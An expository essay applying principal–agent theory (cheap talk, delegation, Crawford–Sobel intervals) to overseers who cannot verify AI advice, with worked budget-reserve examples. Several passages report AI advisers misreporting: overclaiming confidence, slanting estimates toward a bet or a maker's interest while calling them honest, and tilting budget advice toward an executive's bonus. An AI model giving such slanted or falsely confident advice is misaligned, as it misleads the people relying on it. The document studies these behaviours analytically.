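# Delegation versus communication when AI advice cannot be verified

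## An overseer who knows less than her adviser

A person with the right to make a decision can use the knowledge of someone better informed in two ways. She can ask for advice and then decide herself, which is called communication, or she can hand over the decision and promise not to interfere, which is called delegation. Economists have studied both since the late 1970s, mostly with firms and governments in mind, where the better-informed party is a division manager, an official or a financial adviser. AI systems now give advice too, and much of it goes to people who cannot tell, from what they know or could find out in time, whether it is any good.

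Suppose a finance officer must decide what share of her city's budget to hold in reserve next year. The right share, a number between 0 and 1, depends on how tax receipts hold up, which bridges need repair and much else. An AI system has worked through records that she has no time to read, and it recommends 0.35. She can adopt, adjust or ignore that figure. She could instead have let the system set it.

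The maintainer of a software project faces a cruder choice, because she can only accept or reject a proposed change. Somebody has submitted one several hundred lines long, and an AI system that has read it against the rest of the project recommends accepting it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a related case, in which a software engineer decides, for each feature request in turn, whether to let a coding agent do the work or do it herself. That case concerns who writes the code rather than who decides whether to accept it.

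### The vocabulary

Economists would call the finance officer and the maintainer principals, because each has the right to decide but knows less than her adviser. The AI system is the agent. It knows the state, the fact that determines the right action, and the principal does not. For the finance officer, the state is the share that would serve the city best. For the maintainer, it is the overall merit of the change, given what it fixes, what it breaks and how much work it will take to maintain.

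The bias, b, is the distance between the action the agent wants and the action the principal would want if she knew the state. The theory does not require the agent to have feelings or intentions; the action it wants is the one it would take if the decision were its own. Suppose that the people who rated a system's answers during training penalized shortfalls more than idle money. The system might then settle on reserves five percentage points higher than the finance officer would choose with the same facts, and b would be 0.05. In the software case, a biased system has a lower bar for accepting changes, so it would let in some that the maintainer would reject if she understood them.

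Cheap talk is advice that costs nothing to give, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The recommendation of 0.35 is cheap talk if the system could as easily have produced 0.45 without the finance officer being able to tell the difference. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper on advisers who incur a cost when they lie, contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", where an adviser may withhold facts but cannot lie. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) similarly distinguishes hard information, which the other party can verify immediately and at no cost, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A failing test that the maintainer can run herself is hard information, while the AI system's assurance that a change is safe is soft information.

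Verification means any check, such as running the test, that gives the overseer information about the state without requiring her to trust the adviser. Asking the adviser whether it is sure is not verification, because she would still have to trust its answer.

In strict delegation, the agent makes the decision and the principal has made a commitment not to interfere that she will not or cannot break. The commitment matters because, once the agent has revealed what it knows, she may have reason to break her word and decide for herself. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, studies a principal who can fix in advance who holds which decision, but cannot bind herself to use the agent's information in any particular way. A finance officer delegates if she gives the system control of the reserve account and locks herself out, but not if she keeps the approval button and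 announces that she will go along with whatever it recommends.

Aghion and Tirole's paper is best known for distinguishing formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions. Aghion and Tirole trace the idea to Max Weber, who noted that a bureaucracy's staff may exert substantial control over it even though they own none of its means of administration. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI decision support, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Effective delegation is the limiting case, in which the overseer keeps formal authority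 but the decision always follows the adviser's recommendation.

### The common model

Much of the theory uses one small model for its worked numbers, and Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, sets it out compactly. His principal is an investor, his agent is a financial adviser and the action is the amount invested, so it is a short step to a budget reserve. The state, x, can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely (a uniform distribution). The agent knows x exactly. The principal knows only that every value is equally likely, though she does know the agent's bias b. Under communication the agent sends a message and the principal then picks the action, a. Under delegation the agent picks a. Either way, each side bears a loss equal to the square of the distance between the action and the one it wanted:

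principal's loss = (a − x)²

agent's loss = (a − (x + b))²

If the right reserve is 0.30 and b is 0.05, the finance officer's preferred reserve is 0.30 and the system's is 0.35. By convention b is zero or positive, since the case of an adviser who leans towards low reserves is symmetric.

Ottaviani justifies the shape of the agent's loss by giving the adviser two objectives. The professional objective is to give accurate recommendations and keep the customer, and the partisan one comes from commissions on the funds invested. Accuracy alone would put the adviser's ideal at x, and the commission raises it to x + b.

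An overseer with quadratic losses prefers frequent small misses to occasional large ones with the same average size, because squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately. If four decisions each miss by 0.1, the loss on each is 0.01. If one misses by 0.4 and the other three are exactly right, the average miss is still 0.1, but the average loss is 0.04, four times as much.

Because nobody knows in advance which state will come up, the fair way to judge an arrangement is by its expected loss: the average squared distance between the action taken and the action best for the principal, over all the states that might occur. The simplest case is a finance officer with no adviser at all. She must pick one number blind, and suppose she picks 0.5. If the right share turns out to be 0.5 she loses nothing; if it is 0.1 or 0.9 she loses 0.4², or 0.16. Averaging over every state from 0 to 1 gives

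expected loss = ∫₀¹ (0.5 − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The square root of 1/12 is about 0.29, roughly the size of a typical miss. Any other blind guess does worse, because it adds the square of its distance from 0.5 to the expected loss. Always choosing 0.35, for instance, gives an expected loss of 0.083 + 0.15², or about 0.106. Since 1/12 is the lowest expected loss the principal can reach with no information, an adviser is worth having, under either arrangement, only if it brings her expected loss below that.

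When x is close to 1, x + b exceeds 1, but a city can't hold more than its whole budget in reserve. Ottaviani's formulas for plain delegation still allow actions above 1, which makes little difference as long as b is small.

The software example needs more adjustment because the maintainer can only accept or reject a change. The merit of a change can still be a number x between 0 and 1. Suppose she would accept any change with x of at least 0.5, and the AI system, with a bias of 0.1, would accept any change with x + 0.1 of at least 0.5. The two then disagree only about changes with merit between 0.4 and 0.5, which are a tenth of all changes if merit is uniformly distributed. Bias still measures a distance between what the two sides want, but the quadratic losses no longer describe how bad a mistake is.

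### Where the ideas come from

Bengt Holmström took up the problem in his Stanford dissertation of December 1977, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, from which Holmstrom (1979) also drew an article on supervision and imperfect information. The paper on delegation itself, *On The Theory of Delegation*, circulated as a discussion paper in 1980 and appeared in print in 1984. Its principal has full power of commitment: she decides in advance which actions to allow and lets the agent choose among them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, took the opposite case, a receiver who can promise nothing and acts on the sender's message as she sees fit, and asked how much of the sender's information gets through. The two papers cite each other. (Crawford and Sobel's existence theorem has held up, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the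 proof and supplied a correct one nearly forty years later.)

Aghion and Tirole introduced authority in 1997 with a model in which a principal and an agent both have to work to find anything out, so control of a decision depends on who has done the work. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, then compared delegation with cheap talk and asked which a principal should choose. Ottaviani's 2000 draft makes the same comparison for a uniform state and quadratic losses. AI came into this literature late, and Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, remark that economic theory has only recently begun to study the problems raised by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose objectives differ from those of the people it serves.

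### How well an AI adviser fits

The theory's two main assumptions fit AI advice well. An AI adviser often knows more than its overseer, at least in the sense of having read what the overseer has not, and its reasons are hard to check. Fudenberg and Liang point out that misalignment may be difficult to detect because people do not fully understand a system's internal process, and they show that comparing its reports with known facts can give little protection. For example, a designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. The AI has access to an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment, and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with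 everything the designer knows, and the designer treats only the larger group, where nobody needs it.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give another reason to prefer cheap talk to other models of AI advice: a language model speaks after it has seen the facts and cannot commit in advance to an externally verified policy for reporting them. The user has some influence over the risks of cheap talk, which, according to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), are greatest in unstructured exchanges, where the user demands few sources and little proof.

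The assumption that the principal knows b is much harder to defend. A client can ask a financial adviser about commissions, but nobody can look up the bias of a language model. A model that leans towards high reserves may not lean towards accepting code, and its bias may change with the next update. A bias can also arise without anybody planning it. Arghal and colleagues note that tuning models on human feedback, now standard practice, has induced manipulative and sycophantic behaviour. Theorists have replaced the known b in various ways. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI either has exactly the designer's objective or aims to do harm, and the designer cannot tell which. Ottaviani has a version in which the adviser is equally likely to be biased up or down. The agent in *The Confidence Game* is either honest or strategic and also varies in ability, and the user has to learn about both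 from the same record of successes and failures.

An adviser can also give bad advice because it is mistaken. The basic model rules this out, so the agent's advice goes wrong only because its preferences differ from the principal's. Ottaviani relaxes this assumption with an adviser whose signal is sometimes pure noise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) instead assumes that the agent fully shares the principal's payoffs, so the only question is whether she should rely on its beliefs. The maintainer has both problems. A bad recommendation might come from a system that sets the bar too low or from one that misread the code, and the two look the same from the outside.

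The part of the theory of advice that concerns how to reward an adviser for candour also fits AI badly, because an AI system earns no salary that an overseer could cut. Ottaviani, for example, devotes a section to fees that depend on the recommendation. The problem is smaller for Aghion and Tirole's model, which already assumes, for simplicity, an agent who earns a constant wage and does not respond to monetary incentives. The company behind the system does respond to money, though. The agent in *The Confidence Game* collects a fee for every task the user gives it, whether or not the work succeeds, and a seller's shopping assistant has a similar stake in a purchase.

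Crawford and Sobel's model may fit AI advisers worst on honesty. Its sender chooses whatever message serves it best, whereas developers train AI systems to tell the truth. A model in which the sender can lie but faces a penalty for it might describe such systems better than cheap talk does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's role and showed them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. The models mostly reported the state plus their own bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. Arghal and colleagues got a less reassuring result from their own game, in which a model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Both games are artificial, and their messages differ (a number in one, a choice between high and low confidence in the other), but they suggest that honesty training has not made Crawford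 and Sobel's strategic sender irrelevant.

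## What an overseer can learn from advice she cannot check

Suppose the finance officer's system leans ten percentage points high, so that b is 0.1, and the right reserve this year is 0.30. The system's target is then 0.40. If she takes its figures at face value, it can report 0.40 and get that reserve. But she knows b, so she might always subtract 0.1 from its report. A system that accounted for this would report 0.50, and she would then do better to subtract 0.2, and so on without end.

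An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing its own while the other's stays the same. In equilibrium the system can't convey everything it knows, and Ottaviani explains why. Suppose the principal could work out the exact state from every message. When the state is 0, the system could send the message it normally sends when the state is b. She would conclude that the state is b and choose b, which is what the system wants, and its loss would fall from b² to zero. Because the system would gain by misleading her in this way, messages that always reveal the exact state can't be part of an equilibrium.

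### Why vague advice is believable

Advice that the finance officer cannot check can still inform her if it is vague enough. Suppose the system can send only two messages, "low" when the right share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If she hears "low", she knows only that the share lies between 0 and 0.3, so she picks the midpoint, 0.15. If she hears "high", she picks 0.65. The system can no longer exaggerate slightly. When the right share is 0.20, the system wants 0.30, but it can get only 0.15 or 0.65. Since 0.15 misses by 0.15 and 0.65 misses by 0.35, it truthfully sends "low".

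The wording of the messages doesn't matter. The system could report a figure picked at random from the right interval, and the overseer would learn no more from "0.217" than from "low".

The position of the boundary matters. When the state is exactly 0.3, the system's preferred response is 0.40. This is 0.25 away from both of the finance officer's responses, 0.15 and 0.65, so the two messages are equally good for the system. If the boundary were at 0.5, the officer would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75. In a state of 0.45, the system's preferred response would be 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would send "high" when the truth was "low".

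Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the game has this form. The agent divides the range of states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which one the state lies in. The indifference condition then fixes the lengths. Take two neighbouring intervals that meet at t, the lower one of length L and the upper one of length L′. The principal responds to them with t − L/2 and t + L′/2. An agent whose state is exactly t wants t + b, and it must be equally far from both:

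L/2 + b = L′/2 − b

L′ = L + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N of them and the shortest has length L₁, their lengths must add up to 1:

N·L₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

L₁ has to be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1, and this caps the number of intervals. The largest N that satisfies it is

N = −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

When b is 0.1, the expression is 1.79, so N is 2, and the two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, as in the example. Three intervals would not fit in a range of length 1, because the second and third would be 4b and 8b longer than the first, and those differences alone add up to 1.2.

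Because the intervals get longer, an adviser biased toward high recommendations is most precise when its recommendation is low. With a bias of 0.04, there are four intervals, of lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. For much the same reason, a salesman who recommends the cheaper model is easier to believe than one who recommends the more expensive one.

### What vague advice is worth

Within an interval of length L, the principal's average squared miss is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Each interval thus adds L³/12 to her expected loss. For the finance officer this gives (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, against 0.083 with no adviser at all. Summing over N intervals gives the general formula:

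expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal. With b at 0.1 the terms are 0.021 and 0.010. For small biases the total is close to b/3. (Ottaviani's draft leaves out the square in the first denominator when it introduces the formula, so its own approximation for small b, which grows with the square root of b, is too high.)

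The system gains nothing from its bias. Its expected loss is the finance officer's plus b², or 0.041, whereas it would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact state. The bias doesn't raise the average reserve either. The finance officer chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as with an unbiased adviser. Ottaviani concludes that a company wastes its money by paying a financial adviser to push its products when every customer recognizes the bias and corrects for it, because the payment only makes the advice vaguer.

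There is also an equilibrium in which the finance officer ignores the system. If she ignores it, the system gains nothing by sending informative figures and may as well send random ones, and if the figures are random, she is right to ignore them. This equilibrium exists at every level of bias, including zero, and is the only one once b reaches 0.25. Below that there may be several, because an equilibrium can have any number of intervals up to N. Economists usually assume the most informative one, because both sides expect to do better in it, but nothing in the model guarantees that an overseer and her adviser will reach it.

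A principal learns even less from a biased adviser that also makes mistakes. Ottaviani supposes that the adviser sees the true state with probability t and otherwise sees pure noise. The principal therefore discounts every report towards 0.5, but the bias stays the same size, so the adviser behaves as if its bias were b/t. When b is 0.1, advice can be informative only if t is above 0.4. An unbiased adviser would be of some use at any t above zero.

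### Eight language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the theory's exact forecast to score eight language models acting as senders. They tested five levels of bias, from 0 to 0.12, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. The three main prompts described the same payoffs in different words. One was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed accurate and honest communication. The researchers preregistered the design for four of the models, and later added two more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They made 39,569 calls in total.

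Their main measure is normalized mutual information. They divide the states into 20 equal bins and calculate what share of the uncertainty about the bin a message removes. A message that identifies the bin scores 1, and a message unrelated to the state scores 0. The table compares the models' average scores under the three main prompts with the score of the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias b | Intervals in theory | Principal's loss in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
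|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact state | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its calls, above the 10 per cent limit set in advance.

The models' reports revealed less about the state when the bias was higher, as the theory predicts, but at every positive bias they revealed far more than the theory allows. The models reported the state plus the bias rather than an interval, and at a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Prompting for honesty rather than the highest payoff made a negligible difference.

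The paper's title is generous in calling such advisers truthful, because a model that is given 0.300 and reports 0.420 has made a false statement. A reader who takes that figure at face value ends up with the action the model was instructed to aim for.

To test whether the models had simply failed to work out the equilibrium, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The reasoning models then often stated a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four other models almost never did.

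They almost missed this result. Their software played the receiver by taking the first number in each message and fitting a single straight line from those numbers to the states. That works when every message is a bare number. Under the hint, some messages read "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, and the software put the 7 and the 0.51 on the same scale. At the lowest bias, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages, but the software classed it as a sender with two intervals. Separately, their rule for counting intervals could not find more than two in any data. They corrected both faults and added a check that extracts the stated interval from the text and compares it with the theory, without any fitting. The figures for the hint condition are based on that check.

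A correct interval doesn't prove that a model derived it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the formula for this textbook case is very likely in the training data. They also ran a version with a false hint, which gave the number of intervals as two more than can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true partition despite the hint in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. Every other model did so in at most 2 per cent, and GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels that fitted the impossible number. Under the correct hint, GPT-5.5 may have been computing the partition, or only producing one to match the number it was given.

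A more serious problem with reading these results as evidence of honesty is that the models had nothing to gain from being vague. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from each model's own messages how to recover the state. With this receiver, a model that reveals everything loses b², and a model that sends intervals loses more. Following the hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 cases. The experiment therefore can't show what the same models would do with a reader they could gain from misleading. The study is also a preprint about an abstract game with a single number to report, and the prompt stated the bias outright.

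### People exaggerate too

Human subjects don't send intervals either. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. Senders revealed more about the state, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the most informative equilibrium allows. Average payoffs were still very close to the theoretical ones. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, reviewed 25 years of such experiments. They found good support for the claim that people transmit less information as their interests diverge, but little or none for the theory's main prediction about what they will send. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found over-communication among Taiwanese subjects in a game with five possible states.

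Hsieh and Wang use a level-k approach, which sorts subjects by how many steps ahead they reason. At the lowest level, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes her. A sender one step up expects the receiver to believe her, so she adds her bias to the truth. A receiver one step further on subtracts that bias, and the next sender adds more. The influence of the honest starting point would disappear completely only if everyone reasoned infinitely many steps ahead.

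On that scale the language models look like senders who have taken one step. Ottaviani's paper has a related result for an adviser who addresses a mixed public, in which a share p of the principals is sophisticated and the rest follow recommendations to the letter. For any p strictly between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the adviser reports

x + b/(1 − p)

Sophisticated principals subtract the exaggeration and learn the state exactly, while credulous ones believe the report as sent. If half the public is credulous and b is 0.1, the adviser overstates by 0.2, and a credulous principal's loss is 0.04, more than the finance officer's 0.031. Ottaviani doubts that all his conclusions about the public's welfare would hold if actions could not exceed 1. If all the principals are credulous, the report is x + b, which is exactly what the models sent. The models' messages are consistent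 with adding the two numbers in the prompt out of habit, and also with a calculated reply to readers who believe what they are told. An AI system that advises millions of people faces a mixed public, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question whether models reproduce, amplify or weaken the human departures from theory. The models' offsets were more regular than one would expect from human volunteers.

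### When an exaggeration can be subtracted

An overseer who faced one of these models and knew that b was 0.12 could subtract 0.12 and lose nothing. If she knows only that the system adds either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal chances, the best simple correction is to subtract the average, 0.10. That leaves her off by 0.08 every time, in a direction she can't determine. Her expected loss is 0.0064, the variance of the exaggeration. If she also has the average wrong, the square of that error is added to her expected loss.

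The overseer could try to estimate the exaggeration in the AI's advice from past cases in which the right answer later became known. That would work if the exaggeration were a fixed property of the system, but recent experiments suggest it often isn't.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt included a note that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In other runs the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the note, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about nine times in ten, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent of the time. In one run Claude Opus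 4.6 started at 54 million spots and lowered its estimate to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while the summary of its reasoning described the estimate as honest. Most of the answers shown to users did not mention any bias.

Subtracting a constant would not correct such an estimate, because the direction and size of the bias depended on the threshold. The cause of the bias isn't entirely clear either. It was as large, or nearly as large, when the only stake was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked, and a bias in that case is hard to describe as a moral preference.

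Betley and colleagues also asked a less contrived question than the giraffe bet, one an ordinary investor might ask: how likely is the AI bubble to burst in the next five years? Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic, which makes them, than when the user mentioned another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. So an overseer who assumed that every system favours its maker would have corrected Gemini's answers in the wrong direction and GPT's for no reason. The researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking, since they developed the tests mainly on Claude models, and they note that many of the biases are small.

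A single system may slant its advice differently depending on whom it works for. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. The chief executive stood to earn a bonus of $250,000 if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials forecast income was slightly above that target. In others it was $30,000 short, and a spending cut would secure the bonus. Two sentences in the prompt set whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models had instructions to be objective.

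When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts that were larger by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor. The evidence that the reporting line adds this extra 3.8 points is modest (p = 0.065, one-sided), but a follow-up on four models strengthens it. In the follow-up, the models always reported to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 when it went to a fellow executive. The effect also varied considerably between models and was not significant in three of the eight. A board member who received one of these recommendations would have to know how the company had set up the system before she could correct for the effect.

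If the overseer knows what the interest is, she can reduce its influence on the advice. So and Imas found that a general instruction to identify conflicts of interest before recommending anything reduced the effect by about a quarter, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true reduction may be zero. An instruction that named the bonus as a conflict and forbade the model to consider it cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. The influence of sponsors on product recommendations may be even easier to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed it in all twelve models tested, though such prompts do not solve the problem of harmful products.

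These remedies, like subtraction, assume that the adviser doesn't adjust to them, but human advisers do. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private preferences repeatedly advise the same receiver. The senders exaggerated from the start and did so more as the rounds went by, and communication broke down. A language model can't learn between conversations that the finance officer has begun to subtract 0.1. But it might find her policy in the documents she gives it, and its next version might learn about the subtraction if the developer trains it on the reserves that finance officers actually set.

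Where the adviser does adjust, an overseer can even be better off not knowing which way it leans. In Ottaviani's version, the bias is +b or −b at even odds. If b is 0.1, a report of 0.40 means that the truth is as likely to be 0.30 as 0.50, so the overseer has no reason to correct the figure. She adopts it, which gives the adviser the decision it prefers and no reason to exaggerate further. She departs from the report only near the ends of the range, because she never goes below b or above 1 − b. Her expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.009 for a bias of 0.1, less than a third of the 0.031 she would lose if she knew that the adviser leaned high. The result depends on even odds. If she came to think an upward bias more likely, she would start to shade the figures down, and the adviser would again have a reason to inflate them.

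## When handing over the decision beats asking for advice

The finance officer whose system leans 0.1 high can expect a loss of 0.031 if she takes its advice and then decides for herself. If she lets it set the reserve instead, it has no incentive to be vague, because its information goes straight into the decision. It sets every reserve exactly 0.1 too high, so her loss is 0.1², or 0.01, in every state. That is about a third of her expected loss if she keeps the decision.

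Dessein made the general version of this comparison. In the common model, a principal who delegates loses control and has an expected loss of b², while one who asks for advice keeps control but loses information. The table gives her expected loss at three levels of bias. At the highest, the adviser can tell her nothing she could believe, so asking for advice is no better than having no adviser.

| Bias b | Delegation | Communication | No adviser |
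|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Subtracting b² from the formula for communication gives the margin by which delegation wins:

communication loss − delegation loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3

With two intervals, the last term is zero and delegation is better by 1/48, or about 0.021, whatever the bias. With more than two, both terms are positive. So delegation is better for every bias below 0.25, that is, whenever the adviser could tell the principal anything. Ottaviani concludes that the uniform model with quadratic losses has no real trade-off between useful advice and delegation.

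Delegation is still better than choosing alone for a small range of biases at which advice is worthless. At a bias of 0.27, the system can't give the officer any credible advice, but she loses 0.073 if it decides for her and 0.083 if she picks 0.5 without its help. The two losses are equal when the bias b satisfies b² = 1/12, at about 0.289. Above that, she should ignore the system and choose 0.5.

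An overseer does better to delegate when her adviser's bias is small, even though its advice improves as the bias shrinks. For a small bias b, her loss is close to b/3 if she asks for advice and is b² if she delegates, so the loss from delegation falls much faster as b shrinks. At a bias of 0.01, she loses about 33 times as much by asking for advice as by delegating.

Delegation does better mostly because it avoids large errors, which squared loss penalises disproportionately. When the system leans 0.1 high and the officer asks for advice, her decision can be off by as much as 0.35, and it is off by more than 0.1 in 60 per cent of states. When the system decides for itself, the decision is always off by 0.1.

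The system also does better under delegation, because it can set the reserve that best meets its own objective. Both gain only if the officer keeps her promise not to interfere.

### Bias measured against uncertainty

Dessein's general condition is that a principal prefers delegation as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment. In the common model, where the state is uniform between 0 and 1, the officer should delegate if the system's bias is smaller than the state's standard deviation, about 0.289.

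Suppose she already knows from last year's accounts that the right share lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If she picks 0.3, her expected loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.003. The system would still choose a share 0.1 too high, so her loss from delegating is still 0.01, and she should now keep the decision. Delegating would be better only if the system's bias were below 0.058.

Ottaviani finds that delegation also beats informative advice when the adviser makes mistakes. If the adviser's signal is pure noise half the time and b is 0.1, the principal's expected loss is 0.073 under delegation, 0.078 with advice and 0.083 with no adviser. (Ottaviani's own formula for advice must contain a slip, since in this case it gives 0.083 however much the messages reveal. The 0.078 comes from a corrected version, which leaves his conclusion standing.)

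The figure for delegation assumes that the agent knows how unreliable it is and pulls every estimate towards 0.5 to compensate. An agent that took its noisy signal at face value would leave the principal with a loss of 0.093, more than a blind guess would. So overconfidence alone can remove the case for delegation, even if the agent's goals stay the same. The false claims of confidence in Arghal and colleagues' game suggest that overconfidence is a realistic worry for AI.

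The result also needs a state that can take any value in a range. Imagine that the right reserve is 0.2 if a federal grant arrives and 0.6 if it doesn't, and that only the system knows which. With its bias of 0.1 it wants 0.3 or 0.7. When the truth is 0.2, the officer's two possible responses are 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.2 is closer to what the system wants, so it tells her the truth. It is truthful in the other case as well. She learns everything and loses nothing, whereas delegation would still cost her 0.01. A biased adviser has to be vague when it could get away with a slight exaggeration, and here there is no slight exaggeration to make. Many questions that people put to AI systems have only a few possible answers, and for these asking can be better than delegating. (If the decision itself is only to accept or reject, the two arrangements can come to the same thing, according to *Accept or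 Reject*.)

### Someone in between

When the agent's bias is large, the principal may do better by handing the decision to a third party whose bias lies between hers and the agent's. Dessein identified cases where this arrangement is best. He wrote in an early version of the paper that the intermediary limits the loss of control while preserving sufficient communication.

In the common model, a system with a bias of 0.3 is too biased either to advise the finance officer or to decide for her. Suppose she hands the decision to a budget director who is biased upward by 0.15 and knows no more about the right share than she does. His bias and the system's differ by only 0.15, so the system can credibly tell him whether the right share is below or above 0.2. He sets the reserve at 0.25 or 0.75, which is the midpoint of the interval plus his own bias. The officer's expected loss is 0.066, compared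 with 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.09 if she lets the system decide.

The director is useful only because the system is so biased. If its bias were below about 0.17, the information lost by adding an intermediary would outweigh the control gained, so the officer should delegate to the system directly.

An overseer can't always deal directly with the informed party. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who can reach an informed junior official only through a senior one. If she delegates, the senior decides how much discretion to give the junior. When the senior's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, the minister can do as well as if she dealt with the junior directly, provided she sets the right limit on what the senior may allow. If the junior has an upward bias of 0.1, the minister's expected loss is then about 0.009. A senior with a downward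 bias of 0.1 would restrict the junior too tightly and raise the loss to 0.015.

A senior who is biased in the opposite direction is more useful for passing on advice. He makes the junior's reports less precise, so the junior gains less from exaggerating and reveals more. For some levels of bias, the minister does better by keeping the decision and getting advice through such a senior than by delegating down the chain, which reverses Dessein's conclusion. But a minister who could deal directly with the junior would have a better option than either.

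In Park and Squintani (2024), a leader can consult an adviser whose views are close to her own, a more biased adviser with better information, or both. She may delegate the consulting along with the decision, but only to the adviser who ends up with the better information. An organization that put a second AI system between its staff and a more capable system would face a similar choice, and would need to know the bias of both systems to choose well.

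### When the overseer should keep the decision

So far the adviser has always adjusted its messages to how the principal will use them. The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't do this, so an overseer who can correct for their bias does better by keeping the decision.

She doesn't need to know the bias exactly to correct for it. If a system adds either 0.02 or 0.18 at even odds, her average loss is 0.0064 when she subtracts the average bias and 0.0164 when she delegates. With an adviser of this kind, she should keep the decision as long as her correction is closer to the average exaggeration than zero is. Dessein's result would apply again if the system began to exaggerate in response to her corrections.

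Uncertainty about the direction of the bias favours advice even when the adviser does adjust. In Ottaviani's case, where the bias is equally likely to be up or down, the principal loses b² if she delegates and always loses less with advice. The difference is tiny at a bias of 0.1, but at 0.3 she loses 0.054 with advice, 0.09 if she delegates and 0.083 if she decides alone.

Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, similarly added an uncertain bias to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that keeping control and asking the expert can be best. Ottaviani conjectures, however, that Dessein's result survives when the principal knows the bias is positive but not how large it is. Both situations occur with AI. An investor who asks a model about the company that made it can't be confident which way the model is biased, as Betley and colleagues' results show. A finance officer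 who has seen a system overshoot year after year knows the direction of the bias but not its size.

#### What the system cannot see

Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, study an adviser with expertise on only some of the relevant factors. The factors outside its expertise can make its advice better or worse, depending on what they call the effective bias. They find that with quadratic losses, there is no general answer to whether the principal should delegate, however close the two sides' preferences are.

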